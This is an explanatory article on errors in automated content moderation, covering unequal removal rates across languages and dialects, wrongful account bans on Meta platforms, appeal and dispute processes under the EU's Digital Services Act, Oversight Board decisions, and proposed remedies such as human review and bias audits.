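Suppose 95% of the legitimate posts on a platform are in English and 5% are in Arabic. If software wrongly removes 0.5% of the English posts and 10.5% of the Arabic ones, it removes 1% of legitimate posts overall, but a legitimate Arabic post is 21 times as likely to be removed as an English one. If engineers then cut the English rate to 0.3%, the overall rate falls to about 0.8%, and the company can truthfully report an improvement even though the Arabic rate has not changed.

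Appeals can correct such mistakes only for people who file them, and only if somebody examines the case properly.

### Arabic, then and now

The best-known figure on unequal mistakes comes from internal Facebook documents the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked about five years ago. According to EFF, Facebook's software for detecting terrorist content "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time". EFF doesn't state what the 77% is a share of. It probably means that 77% of the Arabic posts the software removed as terrorist content were legitimate, or more than three for every correct removal. It can't mean that the software deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts, because Facebook would have had few Arabic posts left.

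That figure is too old to show how Meta's current software performs, but newer tests still find problems with Arabic. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five openly available systems in eleven languages, ranging from a keyword list to two current multilingual models. They checked how well each system ranked hateful posts above similar-looking harmless ones, such as a post using a slur as an insult above one using the same slur in solidarity. The systems did worse than an individual native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language.

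More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew as the systems improved. Tonneau and colleagues also found that classifiers did especially badly on tweets in non-European languages.

Counting only wrongful removals can hide this problem. Software that can't process a language, and therefore never flags anything in it, has a false positive rate of zero. Speakers of that language would appear to be the best-treated users on the platform while getting no protection from abuse.

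Models with similar overall scores can also make opposite mistakes. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested models on sexist comments in several Arabic dialects and found that a model like GPT-5.6 Terra could wrongly flag religious discussion of modesty, while smaller models trained for the task could miss sexism phrased as a compliment. A platform that chose between them by overall score may not realize that it was also choosing whether religious users or women would bear more of the errors.

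### Slurs that aren't insults

Automated moderation can treat people unequally even in English. Earlier research reviewed by Sabadin and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were in African American English. Part of the problem was in the training labels. Annotators called fewer tweets offensive when researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in.

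Reclaimed slurs are especially difficult to moderate, because members of a targeted group use them among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models on 300 posts containing such words. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. None of the models reliably agreed with these members, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities.

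When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the models' explanations changed more than their decisions, which suggests that platforms may not reliably correct an LLM moderator by editing its prompt. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which newer models have since overtaken. The community members also judged each post assuming that its author belonged to the group. A platform often doesn't know whether this is true, so some of these posts would be ambiguous to any reviewer.

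EU law requires accuracy figures for each official EU language. Even if every platform published them, they wouldn't reveal most of these differences, because Arabic and Turkish aren't official EU languages and the law doesn't require separate figures for dialects. *FairMon* (2026) used the EU's public database and found large differences between languages in how often platforms automate decisions. But platforms label their own entries, and the labels from X and Meta contradict what those companies report elsewhere.

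### When a subject becomes risky

Mistakes can also be concentrated in posts about one subject. After the Hamas attack on Israel on October 7, 2023, Meta lowered the confidence thresholds at which its software removed content. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, concluded that the software then missed fewer violations but was more likely to remove posts about the war by mistake. According to The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes*, Meta had not restored the old thresholds shortly before the Board's decision.

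A lower threshold can be justified during a war, when a missed threat may be especially dangerous. But much of the resulting harm fell on people who wanted to document or explain the war, and that harm grew the longer the emergency setting stayed in place.

*Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that in October the Oversight Board criticised Meta for removing posts connected with the American "No Kings" protests and Brazil's election. Meta blamed technical glitches, while critics complained of suppression.

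### What a ban takes away

Someone whose post is wrongly removed usually loses only that post, but a wrongly banned user can lose years of photographs, their contacts and their income, as well as the account they would have used to tell people what had happened.

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion under its fraud rules. She appealed, and a week later Meta told her that it would permanently delete all her information and that she couldn't request another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises her case from the *New York Times*.

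The accusation itself can do harm. In June 2025 Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, posted a video of herself with her daughter. Meta treated the video as child sexual exploitation, permanently disabled the Instagram account she had spent nine years building, and rejected her appeal. It restored the account and apologised after ABC News in Australia asked about it, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026). The same article summarises reports by CBC News and The Canadian Press on a later case in Toronto.

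Jasmine Ault lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts in September 2026. She works in marketing, and potential clients could no longer see her portfolio. She appealed and learned within minutes that her case was closed. She then paid $14.99 for a subscription that she thought would get her human support, but it connected her to another chatbot. Meta hasn't said which rule the Facebook account broke, so outsiders can't tell whether the ban was wrong.

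Hackers can make these cases harder to judge, because software can correctly detect that an account is posting abuse and still penalize the wrong person. Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She sent identity documents and complained to the FTC, but made no progress until the *New York Times* intervened.

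More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. Neither the petition nor the individual cases can establish how often bans are wrong. Meta says its older tools, not its new AI systems, banned the five accounts the *Times* asked about.

Meta terminated 108.7 million Facebook accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025. Most were presumably fake, but if one in 1,000 belonged to a legitimate user, about 109,000 people would have lost their accounts.

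### Who drops out of an appeal

To get a banned account back, a user needs to know what she is accused of doing wrong. In the EU, Article 17 of the DSA requires platforms to give reasons for a restriction and to say whether they used automation. Ault, who lives outside the EU, learned only that her account "doesn't follow our rules". Someone who gets an explanation like that can't say much in her defence, and may give up.

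The shopkeeper then has to file a complaint. People who wrote to the Oversight Board said they couldn't appeal or download their own material after a ban. Others never appeal, especially if they have lost only a comment.

If she does complain, Article 20 of the DSA requires the platform to decide under the supervision of qualified staff, not solely by automated means. The Hansons live in the EU, and Constantin describes the rejection of their appeal as automated. If no person was involved, Meta broke that rule, but users can't easily check who decided. The rule also doesn't set a minimum time for review, so an employee could technically comply by approving the software's recommendation in a few seconds.

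TikTok's figures give an idea of how much time proper review would take. Its EU users filed about 2.5 million complaints a month in late 2025, or about 32 per EU moderator each working day. Reviewing them would take each moderator 43 minutes of an eight-hour day at 80 seconds per complaint, but more than five hours at ten minutes per complaint.

According to the European Commission, users appealed 165 million decisions in the first two years of the DSA, and platforms reversed 30% of them. Almost 50 million corrections is a real achievement for the law, though about 115 million other appeals failed.

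If the shopkeeper's complaint is one of those, she can take it to a certified dispute body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. Failed appeals to platforms averaged about 58 million a year, or roughly 2,400 for every dispute the Centre received. Including other dispute bodies is unlikely to change that ratio much.

About 12,400 of the Centre's disputes were eligible. It can't take cases about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so a European in Archer's or Rodney's position couldn't use it. The forms are available in only seven languages.

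The Centre made about 10,300 decisions in the year. In 2,907 cases it could examine the disputed material, and it overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them. In the other 7,378, the platform didn't supply the material, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. Nobody reviewed the original decision in these cases, and the platform doesn't have to follow the ruling.

Suspended users fared worst:

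| Account suspension disputes, to March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests from users | more than 14,000 |
| Within the Centre's scope | more than 5,000 |
| Decided after examining the material | fewer than 150 |
| Of those, overturned | about 50 |

The Centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it could examine. If that rate applied to all the eligible cases, about 1,750 people would have been entitled to their accounts back. But the sample is small, and platforms may have been more willing to send material when they had a strong case. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the post that had led to a ban. Unless they deleted the post after reviewing the user's appeal, they can't have reviewed that appeal carefully.

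The Centre took an average of 65 days to decide, so a shopkeeper who complained on November 1 would miss the Christmas season. Some people do get their posts back. Facebook removed an artistic nude by a Czech photographer, who had blurred the nipples to comply with the rules. The photographer disputed the removal in December 2025, and Meta restored the post in March.

### Reports that platforms turned down

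People can also dispute a platform's refusal to remove something. The Centre reviewed 1,433 posts that platforms had left up after users reported them as hate speech, and disagreed with the platform in 70% of cases. The figure was 83% for TikTok and 58% for YouTube.

The 70% rate of wrong rejections can't be generalised to all hate speech reports, because three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 of the cases about posts left online that the Centre reviewed, and they presumably chose clear violations. But platforms should find clear violations easiest, so the figure still suggests a serious problem with how they handle reports.

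These misses harm legitimate users too. After a football match in March 2026, the non-profit Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist posts on Instagram, many of them comparing Black players to monkeys. The Centre ruled against Meta in all 20 cases it had examined, yet several of the posts stayed up. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its reviewed disputes, mostly about posts in Slovak attacking Roma, LGBTQI+ people, migrants and religious minorities. Automated filters had missed some of these posts, and others had never been assessed.

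The three groups received more than 1,000 decisions, but the Centre knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. Someone who wins a dispute over a threat or an insult may therefore still find it online.

### The Oversight Board's first account ban

The Oversight Board used to rule only on individual pieces of content. In June 2026 it published its first decision on a permanent ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board upheld Meta's ban.

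The Board was much more critical of how Meta had reached that decision. The company acted on the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. A user without such contacts would have had no one to ask for help. The Board argued that the delay was also unfair to the account holder, because earlier penalties might have given him more chances to change his behaviour.

Those penalties were weak in any case. Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. Short of a permanent ban, it can only stop them from broadcasting live, which it had done to this user ten times. That restriction does little to prevent threats in ordinary posts, and accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers can't broadcast live anyway. Two of Meta's help pages also listed different thresholds for a 30-day restriction on Facebook users, five strikes on one page and ten on the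 other.

The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments, largely from people who said that Meta had banned them wrongly or without a reason they understood. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child exploitation material. These are individual reports, and people who thought their ban was fair had little reason to write. In the Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026), Vincenzo Roselli describes losing a ten-year-old Facebook page over a company's trademark complaint. He says the company withdrew its complaint, but Meta still didn't restore the page.

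The Board concluded that an appeal is ineffective if the same automated process reviews the same information again. It wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing and people to review borderline cases, particularly where a single violation leads to a ban. Because the case was a pilot, the Board offered these as principles, not formal recommendations. Meta welcomed the decision and promised an update after reviewing the Board's proposals, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

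The Board may go further in a case it announced on December 2, 2026. Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) concerns an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name, a profile picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders, and no other content. This time a human reviewer made the decision that led to the ban, and the user didn't appeal.

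### Why appeals are a second queue

If a surge in posts forces software to make more moderation decisions, it also leads to more appeals. Each appeal that a person reviews leaves even less time for reviewing new posts.

In the earlier example, flagged posts have scores spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the team can make 80,000 first decisions. People decide the most uncertain posts, and software decides the rest. Suppose users appeal 10% of the software's removals, and each appeal takes five times as long as a first decision because the reviewer has to read the user's explanation.

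| | Before the flood | During the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| First decisions by people | 73,300 | 40,000 |
| Posts that software removes | 13,300 | 80,000 |
| Legitimate posts among them | 900 | 16,000 |
| Appeals | 1,300 | 8,000 |
| Share of reviewers' time spent on appeals | 8% | 50% |

The number of flagged posts has only doubled, but the number of appeals has grown sixfold, and the team spends half its time on them. The real increase in appeals could be larger, because wronged users are more likely to appeal and the software is now wrong more often. The calculation also leaves out appeals against human reviewers' decisions.

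A platform could give appeals their own staff so that they don't take reviewers away from the first queue, but the appeals queue would then grow until people waited weeks. Spammers can make this worse by generating a plausible appeal for every account they lose. A different model could help by sorting the appeals, as long as it doesn't reject any by itself and people regularly check the ones it ranks last.

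### Which remedies would help

In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues propose requiring human review before a platform permanently bans an established account run by a person. They wouldn't require it for every account, because one person with a script can create hundreds a second.

Limiting review to established accounts makes it much cheaper. Facebook's terminations in the EU averaged about 600,000 a day. If each review took ten minutes, checking them all would require 12,500 reviewers a day. If 1% were established accounts, 125 would be enough. Criminals would have more reason to buy or hijack old accounts, so reviewers would also need to check for signs of a takeover. Employing 125 reviewers would be a small expense for a company of Meta's size, and reviewing these terminations would probably prevent more harm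 to legitimate users than any other remedy considered here.

A platform could also restore accounts while an appeal is pending. If 35% of suspensions are wrong, restoring them makes sense when a day of wrongful suspension does at least 1.9 times as much harm as a day of access for someone rightly suspended. That may be true of an account suspended for an insult, but not of one suspended for threatening a journalist.

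A safer option in serious cases is to make the account read-only, so that the user can download her photographs and contact details but can't post or send messages. The platform should also postpone deletion until all appeals are over. If the Hansons had been able to save their material and put up an automatic notice telling students where to find them, a mistaken ban would have done much less damage to their business. Even read-only access would need limits where an account contains abuse material.

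Compensation would make the platform pay for some of the harm. Article 54 of the DSA already lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the law, but a wrongful removal isn't automatically a breach. If the platform in the Take It Down Act example also had to pay each wronged user $20, its threshold for removal would rise from 2% to 28%. But if only one wronged user in ten managed to claim, it would rise to only about 5%. Compensation that depends on appeals leaves out the same people as appeals do. Lost sales would also be much easier to prove than the value of 20 years of photographs.

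Random audits can find errors affecting people who never complain. If auditors sample removed posts and find that software has misread a phrase in Moroccan Arabic, the platform can search for other posts removed because of that phrase and restore them. EFF wants companies to audit their systems regularly for bias, particularly in languages with little training data and in conflict zones. Auditors would have to take extra samples from small groups of users, who would barely appear in an ordinary random sample.

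Auditors would also need to be careful when comparing languages. Suppose software is wrong in exactly 10% of its removals in each of 24 languages, and auditors check 400 removals per language. By chance alone, the measured error rates for the best and worst languages would typically differ by about six percentage points. Sabadin and colleagues propose making the gap between the best- and worst-served languages a headline result, but warn that chance exaggerates this gap in a simple comparison. If a language looks unusually bad, auditors should therefore test a fresh sample before concluding that its speakers are worse off. Meanwhile, the platform should restore the legitimate posts the auditors have already found.
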